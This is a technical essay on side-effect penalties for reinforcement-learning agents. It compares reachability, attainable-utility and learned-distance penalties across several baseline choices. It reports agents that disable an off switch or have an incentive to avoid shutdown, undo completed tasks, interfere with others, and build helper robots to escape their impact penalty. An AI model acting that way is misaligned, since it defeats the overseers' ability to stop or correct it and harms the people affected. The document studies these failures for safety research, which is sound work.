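Precedence is probably the better choice at present for catching permanent changes. It is simple to train, and in Turf it prevented a side effect that the agent's reward did not penalize. A quasimetric is worth the extra trouble when a designer needs to tell a short return from a long one, or when a way back can only be pieced together from several recordings.

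No published study seems to have directly compared learned directed distances with simpler signals based on the order of events. Steccanella and colleagues compared their method only with other ways of learning distances, and Xie and colleagues included precedence and a reset policy but no quasimetric. Sorstkins and colleagues didn't run the precedence network they criticize. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a newer signal that compares how likely a step is forwards and backwards, but the signal is meant to detect anomalies.

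A direct comparison would take little work. Someone could train a precedence network and a quasimetric on the same recordings from KeyDoorGridWorld, then count how many of the permanent steps each one flags and how many ordinary steps each flags by mistake.

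## What does an agent do when it is penalized for return distance, and why does the baseline state matter?

An exact return distance would not by itself make an agent behave well. Krakovna and colleagues tested side-effect penalties in grid worlds small enough for the agent to record reachabilities in a table as it explored, without a neural network. Some of the agents still took a customer's food away, broke a vase they had just rescued or pushed a box irreversibly into a corner.

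Krakovna and colleagues trace these failures to two separate choices in the penalty. One is the *baseline state* b, the state that serves as the standard of comparison. The other is the *deviation measure* D, the formula for how far the agent's present state s is from b. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β · D(s; b),

where the weight β sets how much side effects matter compared with the task.

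Return distance is a deviation measure, because it gives the difficulty of getting from state s to any baseline state b. A penalty can therefore use it with a counterfactual baseline, such as the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing.

### From distance to reachability

Krakovna and colleagues work with the reachability R instead of a distance. The successor distance of Myers and colleagues is the negative logarithm of R. To see why, write out p(g | s), the probability that an agent starting in s is in g when the random clock stops:

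p(g | s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · P(the agent is in g after k steps).

Suppose the agent first arrives in g after N steps. The terms before step N are all zero. From step N on, the sum is the same as for an agent that started in g, except that every term has an extra factor of γ^N. Averaging over chance gives

p(g | s) = E[γ^N] · p(g | g),

where γ^N is 0 if the agent never arrives. The ratio p(g | g) / p(g | s) in the successor distance is therefore 1/E[γ^N]. The best policy makes E[γ^N] as large as possible, and that largest value is R(s; g). So

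d(s, g) = −log R(s; g), or equivalently R(s; g) = exp(−d(s, g)).

This requires the same discount factor on both sides and a policy that depends only on the present state, so that an agent arriving in g behaves like one that started there. With γ = 0.9, the robot's four-step climb back to the ledge gives d = 4 × 0.105 = 0.42 and R = exp(−0.42) ≈ 0.66.

### One vase or a hundred

Unreachability, 1 − R(s; b), equals 1 − exp(−d(s, b)), so it depends only on the way back to the baseline.

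*Relative reachability* takes every state into account. It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

(1/|S|) · Σ over all states x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. *Attainable utility*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2019, uses a set of n reward functions in place of the states:

(1/n) · Σ over all reward functions r of |V_r(b) − V_r(s)|.

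Here V_r(x) is the maximum discounted reward of type r that an agent can collect starting from x. Attainable utility uses the absolute difference, so it also penalizes an agent for becoming more capable. Krakovna and colleagues treat whether to count gains as a separate choice, and test both measures counting only losses and counting both losses and gains.

Unreachability and relative reachability are closely related. One of the states x in the sum is the baseline itself. Since R(b; b) is 1, the loss for that state is 1 − R(s; b), which is the unreachability. No other state can have a larger loss. By the triangle inequality, R(s; x) is at least R(s; b) · R(b; x), and therefore

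R(b; x) − R(s; x) ≤ R(b; x) · (1 − R(s; b)) ≤ 1 − R(s; b).

Unreachability is thus the largest of the losses that relative reachability averages. Once the agent can never reach the baseline state, unreachability is 1, and further damage can't raise it.

In this example, a room holds 100 vases, nothing else changes, and damage is measured against the same room with every vase intact. Reachability is undiscounted, so only permanent losses count. For attainable utility, the example assumes that the designer supplies one reward function per vase, worth 1 while that vase is whole.

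| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 (almost exactly) | 1 |

Relative reachability does better than unreachability, but perhaps by less than one would hope. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so breaking the first vase adds half of the maximum penalty and breaking the eleventh adds less than 0.0005. An agent that has broken ten of a hundred vases therefore has almost no reason to avoid breaking the rest. The attainable utility penalty grows in proportion to the damage only because someone chose a reward function for each vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states in relative reachability differently, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, since people care about some states much more than others.

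The paper's worked example has two vases, which gives four possible states. Suppose only the second vase is broken in the baseline, while the agent has broken only the first. The agent can still reach two states, as many as from the baseline, but the relative reachability penalty is ¼ because one of the four states can be reached from the baseline and not from the agent's current state. A penalty based only on the number of states the agent can reach would not reflect this difference.

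### Three baselines

Krakovna and colleagues compare three choices of baseline:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the state in which the agent began.
- The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action.

Doing nothing here means taking a *no-op*, an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

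The starting-state baseline can cause *interference*, in which the agent prevents changes that others or nature would have caused, only to avoid a penalty. If a person eats a sandwich, every state that contains the sandwich becomes unreachable. The penalty doesn't depend on who ate it, so the agent has a reason to take the sandwich away. Under the inaction baseline, the person also eats the sandwich in the comparison world, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen.

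The inaction baseline can cause *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes a wanted result after collecting the reward for it. Suppose the task is to rescue a vase that would break if the agent did nothing. The vase is broken in the baseline state, so an agent that rescues it keeps being penalized for the difference until it breaks the vase. The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive because it penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it.

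But a comparison at that moment misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it falls off the end, the fall is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add *inaction rollouts*. These predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, once from its present state and once from the baseline, and the penalty compares the two futures. For unreachability it becomes

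1 − (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · R(sₖ; bₖ),

where sₖ and bₖ are the predicted states k steps ahead. If the vase falls after two steps and the agent could have retrieved it until then, the penalty is γ², or about 0.98 with γ at 0.99 and R undiscounted.

### What the agents did

Krakovna and colleagues ran a Q-learning agent for 10,000 episodes with each penalty and averaged the results over 20 runs. They scored its behavior with a measure hidden from the agent, where 1 is the desired behavior and 0 is the undesired behavior.

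In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. With no penalty, it scored 0.8. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both made it knock the dish off, and it scored 0. With either inaction baseline, it scored close to 1 under every penalty.

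The agent penalized for unreachability with the starting-state baseline also left the sushi alone, but only because the belt never runs backwards. The starting state is out of reach whatever the agent does, so the penalty is always 1. Victoria Krakovna called this an artifact of the grid world in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. If the agent could carry the dish back to the start of the belt, the starting state would stay within reach only as long as the customer didn't eat the sushi, and the unreachability penalty would encourage interference too.

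The Vase world has a similar belt, and the agent earns a reward of 50 for taking a vase off it before the vase falls. With no penalty, the agent scored 0.98. Under the inaction baseline, discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability both scored 0, because the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Without discounting, neither unreachability nor the version of relative reachability that counts only losses gave the agent an incentive to put the vase back. The agent can easily reverse the rescue, so these measures don't penalize it, and the agent has no penalty to remove by undoing it. Every penalty with the starting-state or stepwise baseline did well.

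Return distance does worst in the Box world, where a box stands between the agent and its goal and the agent loses 1 point per move. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck forever. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. With relative reachability or attainable utility as the penalty, the agent took the longer route and scored close to 1. With unreachability, the penalty based on return distance, it scored 0 with every baseline.

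The agent can't get back to the exact earlier state after either push. Even when it can return the box, it ends up on the wrong side of it. Both pushes therefore have an infinite return distance and an unreachability of 1, so the agent takes the shorter route. A more accurate network wouldn't help, because the true distances are infinite. Krakovna acknowledged in the interview that this exact layout is artificial, but argued that it reflects real differences of degree. A box against a wall has lost some of its possible positions, while a box in a corner has lost nearly all of them.

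The baseline affects how unreachability counts repeated damage. Under the starting-state baseline, an agent that has broken one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking the next 99. The stepwise baseline adds a penalty of 1 each time the agent breaks another vase, for a total of 100. But a single action that brings down a shelf of 100 vases still gets a penalty of 1, the same as the push into the corner.

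In the fourth world, an off switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal, unless the agent disables the switch. With the starting-state baseline, the agent did not disable it under any penalty. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled it under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that count only losses, probably because the agent is switched off in the comparison world and has few options there, so staying on can only add options. Under the versions that also count gains, the agent left the switch alone, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that these versions can discourage an agent from making improvements people want.

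The table shows the results for discounted penalties. Relative reachability counts only losses, and attainable utility counts gains as well.

| Deviation measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Unreachability | Inaction | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | pass | pass | fail | not tested |
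| Relative reachability | Starting state | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass | not tested |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | pass | pass | pass | not tested |

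The failures are stronger evidence than the passes. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score, so a score of 0 means that none of these weights worked. A pass means that at least one did, but outside a test world, a designer has no hidden score for finding that weight. In the interview, Krakovna suggested starting with a heavy penalty and reducing it until the agent does something useful, and admitted that this could overshoot the range of safe values.

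### Going home as one task among many

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that an agent should keep states reachable even if nobody has asked it to visit them, because people may later want it to do something else in the same place. Breaking a vase matters because someone might later want to put flowers in it. They give the agent a bonus for how well it could perform an unknown next task, where each possible task is to reach some state. The bonus is the average of γ^N over these tasks, where N is the number of steps to the goal.

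A reversibility reward is a special case of a reward for being able to complete future tasks, in which the only possible next task is returning to the start. If the present task makes that return impossible, further damage doesn't reduce the agent's reward. For example, an agent that has to break an egg for an omelette would receive the same reversibility reward if it also set the kitchen on fire.

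The bonus alone causes interference. In one example with two states, the world moves from the first to the second by default and can never go back, but the agent can hold it in the first. If γ is 0.99, the agent holds it there unless reaching the second state is at least 100 times as likely to be the next task as reaching the first.

To prevent this, they add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing so far. Both agents set out for the same goal, and the bonus arrives only when both have got there. If the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs m, the bonus is γ^max(n, m). The real agent can therefore gain nothing from a task that would have become impossible anyway. Compared with doing nothing, its loss on each task is

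γ^m − γ^max(n, m) = max(γ^m − γ^n, 0),

which is one term of relative reachability. Where outcomes are certain, the two methods create the same incentives, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that an agent with no other reward then does best by doing nothing.

The comparison of the bonuses used exact tables of values in four grid worlds. The Vase world here has a vase on the shortest path and no belt. In the last world, the agent collects two coins, and two boxes are in its way.

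| Bonus | Sushi: interference per episode | Vase: side effects | Box: side effects | Two coins: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus for returning to the starting state protected the vase, because the agent could do its whole task reversibly. In the last world, coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can't return to the starting state after the first coin. The agent then pushed the boxes against the walls, like an agent with no bonus.

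### The state just before the action

The simplest return distance, d(s′, s), uses another baseline, the state just before the action. If the environment changes only when the agent acts, this is the same as the stepwise inaction baseline, because a no-op changes nothing. But it doesn't work in an environment that changes by itself. While the sushi belt moves, the agent can't get back to the previous state whatever it does, so every action, even a no-op, has an infinite return distance.

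A counterfactual baseline only partly solves this problem. Suppose the dish reaches square 3 as the agent takes a step. If the agent had stayed put, the dish would be on square 3 and the agent in its old place. By the time the agent steps back, the dish is on square 4, so the agent can't reach that baseline state either. Inaction rollouts help if the world eventually stops changing, because once the customer has eaten, only the agent's position differs. Relative reachability works better because it compares which later states are still possible, and these are nearly the same whether or not the agent took the step.

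Turner likes using the previous state as the baseline, but points out in a comment on one of Krakovna's blog posts that it also gives agents a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. Once an agent is off, it can't get back to the previous state, in which it was on.

### The open door and the red light

The stepwise baseline did best of the three baselines compared, but Krakovna and colleagues argue against it in the 2020 paper. In their example, an agent has to leave the house to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. An inaction rollout predicts this when the agent opens the door, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase at that moment, even if it is about to close the door behind it. Once the door is open, the default outcome is that the vase breaks, so leaving the door open adds no penalty. Closing it takes time, so the agent leaves it open and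 the vase breaks.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's username) gives a more alarming version. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and by default it then rolls through a red light and hits a pedestrian. The agent is penalized for the collision when it accelerates. By the time the car reaches the light, the collision is the default, so hitting the pedestrian adds no penalty, and stopping would probably add one. Stuart Armstrong commented that this makes the stepwise penalty time-inconsistent.

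Return distance doesn't solve the door problem. The agent can close the door in one step, so opening it has a short return distance. The vase falls later, while the agent is on its way to the store, so the infinite return distance is assigned to whichever step the agent is taking then rather than to opening the door.

The inaction baseline handles both cases. It is a state in which the door never opened and the car never moved, so the agent has a reason to close the door and to brake. The stepwise baseline discourages this useful kind of offsetting along with the harmful kind.

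### When doing nothing means a crash

The stepwise baseline also depends on what happens when the agent stops acting. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would cause a crash. The agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. Naiff and Goel's (2023) review of this research, *Low-impact agency*, extends the objection to any task where a sudden interruption does harm.

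Krakovna and colleagues expect a better default than the no-op, such as following the road, to be hard to define without reference to the task. Turner suggests training a less capable policy and using it as the default. That policy would have to be good enough to stay on the road, and the penalty would then miss any harm by the agent that the policy would also cause.

### Undoing what should stay done

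The main objection to the inaction baseline is harmful offsetting, as in the Vase world. Vika replies that the task reward should prevent it. The agent there earns its reward once, for taking the vase off the belt, and loses no reward if the vase later breaks. If it earned a reward at every step while the vase was whole, it would have no reason to put the vase back on the belt.

This seems reasonable for a vase but is much harder for a task with far-reaching benefits. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Krakovna for AXRP, gave the example of an AI system that develops a cure for cancer. People then live longer and do things they wouldn't have done if the system had done nothing. The task reward would have to cover all these consequences to outweigh the penalty. Krakovna agreed that this is difficult and had no good answer.

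The problem grows with time, because the longer an agent works, the less its surroundings resemble the world in which it never acted. Naiff and Goel argue that undoing a recent change is often harmless, but undoing an old one can do serious damage because people may have made decisions that depend on it. One remedy in Vika's post is to restart the comparison whenever the agent earns a task reward. This would protect the rescued vase while still encouraging the agent to close the door on its way to the store, but it requires rewards that arrive only when part of the task is complete.

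Random events also make it harder to choose a baseline. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a visitor will knock over a vase. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to let the visitor knock it over if that is going to happen, and otherwise not to break the vase itself. A baseline that averages over the two possibilities is wrong in both cases. The designer can replay the same random events with an inactive agent in a simulator, but not in a real room.

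In the 2021 interview, Krakovna no longer thought the stepwise baseline was a good idea. Krakovna preferred something closer to the inaction baseline, perhaps with restarts, but called the restarts ad hoc. Krakovna was more confident that a good penalty would in some way measure the agent's available options than that anyone would find a satisfying baseline.

### Building a helper

All of these measures depend on what the agent itself can reach, so an agent may be able to lower its penalty by getting something else to do the work. Armstrong develops this objection in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. An agent builds a second robot, programs it to wait for two turns and then pursue the agent's goal, and switches it on. The agent does nothing from then on, so under the stepwise baseline its actual state is always the same as its baseline state, and the penalty is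 zero whatever the second robot breaks. This works for any deviation measure, including return distance.

A commenter on Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* replied that inaction rollouts should account for the helper. When the agent switches it on, the rollouts include the damage the helper is predicted to do, so the agent is penalized then. Armstrong answered that the agent is penalized only once. Designers have to set the penalty weight low enough for the agent to do something useful, and at that weight, building a helper may incur a smaller penalty than doing the task carefully. The outcome depends on the specific values, and neither Armstrong nor the commenter tested it with a trained agent.

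Under the inaction baseline, the result depends on whether the measure penalizes gains or losses. In Armstrong's example, the agent is penalized if it becomes less able to reach a red button. If it gives its legs to an independent helper, it can no longer get to the button and is penalized. If the helper obeys orders, the agent can still have the button pressed, so it avoids the penalty and can send the helper wherever it likes. Attainable utility is meant to limit an agent's power, while relative reachability is meant to keep states within reach. Armstrong concludes that helpers defeat the first purpose much more than the second.

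An agent penalized for return distance could likewise make breaking a vase look easy to undo by building a machine that repairs china on command, even if it never used the machine. If only the agent could operate the machine, the return distance for the vase's owner wouldn't get any shorter.

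## Can learned distances make the counterfactual measures practical?

Relative reachability passed the Box test that return distance failed, but Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that nobody could compute it exactly in anything more complex than a grid world. It requires the reachability between every pair of states and a simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a much larger test world, likewise concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments.

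A learned distance could remove the need for all the pairs. It does much less about the simulator.

### Sampling goals

Since R = exp(−d), a network that outputs successor distances can supply any reachability on demand. Krakovna and colleagues also suggested using a set of representative states instead of all of them. Combining the two ideas, a designer could pick m goal states and estimate the penalty for being in state s instead of the baseline state b as

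(1/m) · Σ over sampled goals g of max(exp(−d(b, g)) − exp(−d(s, g)), 0).

In a world with a million states, a table of all pairs has 10¹² entries, or four terabytes at four bytes each. With 1,000 sampled goals, the estimator needs 2,000 distances per step, 1,000 from b and 1,000 from s. The agent could take 500 million steps before computing as many distances as the table holds. A quasimetric network needs even less computation, because its encoder processes each goal only once. Each step then takes two encoder passes, one for s and one for b, and 2,000 uses of the head's simple formula.

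Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error from sampling 1,000 goals is at most about 0.016. That is small enough to detect the breaking of the first vase in a room of 100, which cuts off half of all states. Breaking the eleventh cuts off only about one state in 2,000, and there is a 61% chance that the sample contains none of the states it cuts off. But the exact measure also barely changes when the eleventh vase breaks, so choosing better goals would help more than sampling more of them.

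### What would have happened otherwise?

The estimator takes the baseline state as an input, so something else has to supply it. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to compute it.

With the stepwise baseline, a designer could avoid predicting the next state by using a distance network that takes an action as well as a state. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes using such a distance, d(s, a, g), to choose actions. The designer could compare d(s, a, g) with d(s, no-op, g). Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, do the same for attainable utility by comparing the learned value of an action with that of a no-op.

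However, the shortcut misses delayed damage, because both distances assume that the agent acts as well as possible from the next step on. For example, if the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the best policy for any goal involving the vase would take it off before it breaks. Inaction rollouts can catch such damage, but they require a model.

The inaction baseline is harder, since it needs the state the world would be in after perhaps hundreds of steps without the agent. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues estimated this state by sampling from the outcomes the agent had seen when it took a no-op, and they assumed that nothing would change in states where it had never tried one. The results were similar to those with an exact model. This kind of sampling suits a grid world, where an agent visits the same states over and over. A robot in a house rarely sees the same state twice,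 so it would need a learned model of the world, and small errors in its predictions could build up over a long run. The estimator would count those errors as changes the agent had made.

### Whose goals?

The designer also has to choose which goals to sample, since people care about some states more than others. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, treats the problem as a game between a person and an AI system. Until the person communicates the true objective, the system maximizes its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. The sampled goals are then guesses about what the person will ask for. This is a sensible way to choose them, but someone still has to decide which objectives are plausible.

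When nobody can list the states, the easy option is to sample goals from recordings, but this over-represents states that the recorded agents visited often. If those agents never entered the kitchen, the sample contains no goals there.

A further difficulty is that attainable utility and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows in an experiment what can happen to other people's options. The agent crosses a small grid and can smash vats in its way. Its penalty for side effects comes from learned value functions for random rewards. In one layout with an empty vat on the shortest path, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 4% to 99.5%.

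In another layout, a person was trapped in the vat. Without the penalty, the agent freed the person 98.7% of the time, apparently because smashing the vat was a shortcut. With the penalty, it did so 0.3% of the time. The penalty still discouraged breaking the vat, as designed, although breaking it was not a side effect in this layout as it was in the other. Tong and colleagues then added a reward for improving the trapped person's situation, and the rescue rate rose to 99.8%. The agent judged that situation from its own experience of being stuck in a vat.

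### Subtracting two long distances

The estimator subtracts one reachability from another, and when both distances are long, small errors in them can change the result by more than the true difference. Suppose a goal is 100 steps from b and 101 steps from s, with γ at 0.99. The true loss is 0.3660 − 0.3624, or about 0.0037. If the network underestimates the first distance by 5% and overestimates the second by 5%, the estimated loss is 0.040, about eleven times the true value. If the errors are reversed, the estimate is zero.

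Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, analyze a similar problem for an agent on a line that has to choose between stepping towards its goal and stepping away. They assume that errors are independent and grow in proportion to the distance. The probability that the agent picks the wrong direction is then

Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1))),

where T is the distance to the goal, σ is the typical relative error and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 5% errors, the agent chooses wrongly 0.2% of the time when the goal is 10 steps away and 39% of the time when it is 100 steps away.

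Small differences between large values are common in practice. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that in the video game Seaquest, the values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average value of a state was about 15. An error of 0.3% in one action's value would be enough to reverse their ranking.

Errors in the learned distances inflate the penalty even when it is averaged over many goals, because the estimator keeps positive differences and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose an action does no harm, and every sampled goal is exactly 100 steps from both s and b. With independent 5% errors, the average penalty is about 0.010, nearly three times the true loss from being one step further away. About 35 such steps would add up to the same penalty as making every one of those goals permanently unreachable.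 If the agent stands still in a static world, s and b are the same state and the errors cancel exactly, so the noise penalizes moving but not standing still.

A quasimetric network limits how much its errors can distort the penalty, because its outputs obey the triangle inequality even when they are wrong. If the network correctly puts s one step from b, it can't also put the goal 95 steps from b and 106 steps from s. As with exact distances, the estimated loss for any goal can't exceed the unreachability of the baseline state, which is 0.01 here. For a goal 100 steps away, the limit is about 0.004. An ordinary value network has no such limit, which is probably the best reason to use a quasimetric for a counterfactual penalty.

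Turner and colleagues prove a related bound for attainable utility. Suppose an agent can reliably get from one state to another in k₁ steps and back in k₂. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the optimal values of the two states differ by at most a fraction 1 − γ^max(k₁, k₂) of the highest possible value. For the robot's drop from the ledge, with a four-step climb back, the bound is about 4% when γ is 0.99. A designer could therefore start with two distances, from s to b and from b to s, and sample goals only if one of them is long.

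Neither bound helps when the agent can't get back to the baseline state. This is the case for both pushes in the Box world, where the penalty has to compare one set of lost goals with another. The size of the network's distances for impossible trips also matters here. One of Wang and Isola's networks gave an average distance of 118 for unconnected web pages. With γ at 0.99, that would mean a reachability of 0.31 instead of 0. If an action made a goal 100 steps away unreachable, the estimated loss would then be 0.06 instead of 0.37.

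To fix this, Turner and colleagues suggest training a network directly on how much better or worse an action is than doing nothing. Park and colleagues get around the problem by choosing intermediate goals. In their example with the goal 100 steps away, setting these ten steps away cuts the chance of a wrong move from 39% to at most 0.5%, because states that are further apart differ more in value. A penalty could similarly compare states every ten steps. This might be acceptable during training in a simulator, but the penalty would come too late to block the step that breaks a vase.

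### The future-task network

No published study seems to have evaluated a trained quasimetric network on the standard side-effect tests. The closest experiment is in a 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, whose future-task bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability when outcomes are certain. Besides using exact tables, they tried a single network that estimates the value of any state for any goal.

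One half of the network turns the current state into five numbers, and the other half does the same for the goal. The network multiplies the matching numbers, adds the products and maps the total into the range from 0 to 1. This formula does not enforce the triangle inequality. For each recorded step, training updated the estimates for 10 goals drawn from a store of 100 states that the agent had visited. The bonus was an average over 10 possible future tasks.

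The table gives the average number of side effects per episode, except in the Sushi world, where it gives the average number of interferences. Both versions of the bonus use the inaction baseline.

| World | No bonus | Exact bonus | Learned bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two coins, two boxes | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three coins, three boxes | 3 | Out of memory | 1.04 |

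The learned bonus prevented 88% of the side effects in the Vase world but only 65% in the largest world. The largest world was also the only one where the approximation was needed, because the exact method ran out of memory there. Without the inaction baseline, the agent with the learned bonus interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode, so the baseline still prevented most of this interference when the values were approximate.

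It's hard to tell how much of the gap comes from errors in the network, because the exact agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and the learned ones used 0.95. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the highest bonus weight that let the exact agents earn the full task reward, but required only 90% of that reward from the learned agents. An obvious next test would be to replace the multiplication with a quasimetric head.

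A learned distance couldn't reproduce the future-task bonus exactly in a world with random outcomes. The bonus depends on when the slower of two agents reaches the goal, so computing it requires the whole distribution of arrival times, while a successor distance gives only the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps to the goal. Suppose reaching a goal takes either 1 or 11 steps with equal probability, and γ is 0.9. The goal's reachability, which is the average of γ^N, is 0.61. Even when the agent is in the baseline state, its bonus for this goal is only 0.46, because the two agents' arrival times vary independently and the later one determines the bonus.

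### A single random reward in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility in SafeLife, a game with billions of states. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, die or stay the same depending on their neighbors. The agent earns rewards for tasks such as creating gray cells or removing red ones, and destroying green patterns along the way does not affect its task reward. The side-effect score compares the green cells at the end with those that would have been there if the agent had not acted.

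Their method has three stages:

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps, and an encoder learns to compress what it sees into a single number. That number becomes the auxiliary reward.
2. A network spends a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent can get after each action.
3. The agent learns its real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty whenever an action changes the attainable auxiliary reward compared with a no-op.

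The results varied a lot between tasks. The comparison is with the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create gray cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create gray cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A much cruder penalty, which roughly counts the cells that differ from the start, prevented more side effects in the second and third tasks, but the agent earned less reward. In the last task, where the world changes by itself, the agent with the crude penalty usually earned nothing. Counterfactual comparison was therefore most useful in a changing world.

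Turner and colleagues were surprised that one auxiliary reward worked well and that four or eight worked worse. In an earlier, much smaller world, good performance had required about five. They also found that rewards built from longer encodings were harder to learn. A plausible explanation is that each added reward introduces errors that can outweigh the benefit of covering more goals. If so, accurate distances to a few goals would be more useful than rough distances to 1,000. However, Turner and colleagues trained a separate network for each reward, whereas a quasimetric network shares what it learns across all goals.

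The penalty required fairly little extra compute, with each run taking about 8 hours of GPU time instead of 6. But its weight had to be chosen carefully, because agents stopped moving altogether when it was very high.

### Penalizing only the final state

*All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) bases its penalty on a distance between states and proves that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. It reports that the penalties prevented side effects in several grid worlds while still letting the agent finish its task.

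A simple way to get the same property, ignoring discounting, is to charge the agent at each step for the increase in its distance D from the baseline. Over an episode of T steps, the charges add up to

(D₁ − D₀) + (D₂ − D₁) + … + (D_T − D_{T−1}) = D_T − D₀.

The agent can move a chair out of its way and put it back with no net penalty. With noisy distances, the errors in the intermediate estimates also cancel, so the total contains only the errors in the first and last estimates, however long the episode. The truncated penalty, by contrast, adds a little false loss at every step. A learned return distance could serve as D, provided its values are finite.

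The drawback is that the agent has no reason to avoid temporary harm, such as blocking a fire exit for an hour. With the inaction baseline, it also has the usual incentive to put a rescued vase back on the belt before the episode ends.

*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) uses a more direct distance from the starting state. When an agent practices changing one part of its environment, the method penalizes changes to the other parts, with weights that adjust for their different ranges. This penalty is easy to compute, but it is the same for a door the agent can close again and a door it has broken, if both have moved equally far. Someone also has to divide the environment into parts first.

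### Calibrating the penalty during use

Choosing the penalty weight has been a problem for all of these methods. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the agent works. They also replace the learned values in attainable utility with arbitrary scores q₁ to q_n, which could come from anything that rates actions. At each step, the agent picks the action a that maximizes

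U(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where U is the agent's own estimate of how useful the action is and a₀ is a safe baseline action, such as a no-op. After the action, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the loss rate the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments to the weight, which rises after harm and falls after harmless steps. A designer could use learned distances by setting qᵢ(s, a) to exp(−d(s, a, gᵢ)) for a set of sampled goals.

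The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Assume that the baseline action never causes a loss and that above some weight λ̄ the agent always chooses it. The weight can then never rise above λ̄ + η, provided it starts no higher than that. Since the weight moves by η(ℓ − α) at each step, this limits the total loss, and the average over the first n steps is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

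where λ₀ is the starting weight. With a target of 5%, λ̄ = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the limit is 16% after 100 steps and about 6% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that offer chances to lie, steal and cause harm. Five small language models scored the actions of a stronger one. In one game, the unconstrained model's violation rate was 21.5%. With targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the rate fell to 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%. The strictest target reduced the average reward from 54 to 39.5, while the loosest left it about the same. Violation rates also stayed close to their targets in a test on coding tasks.

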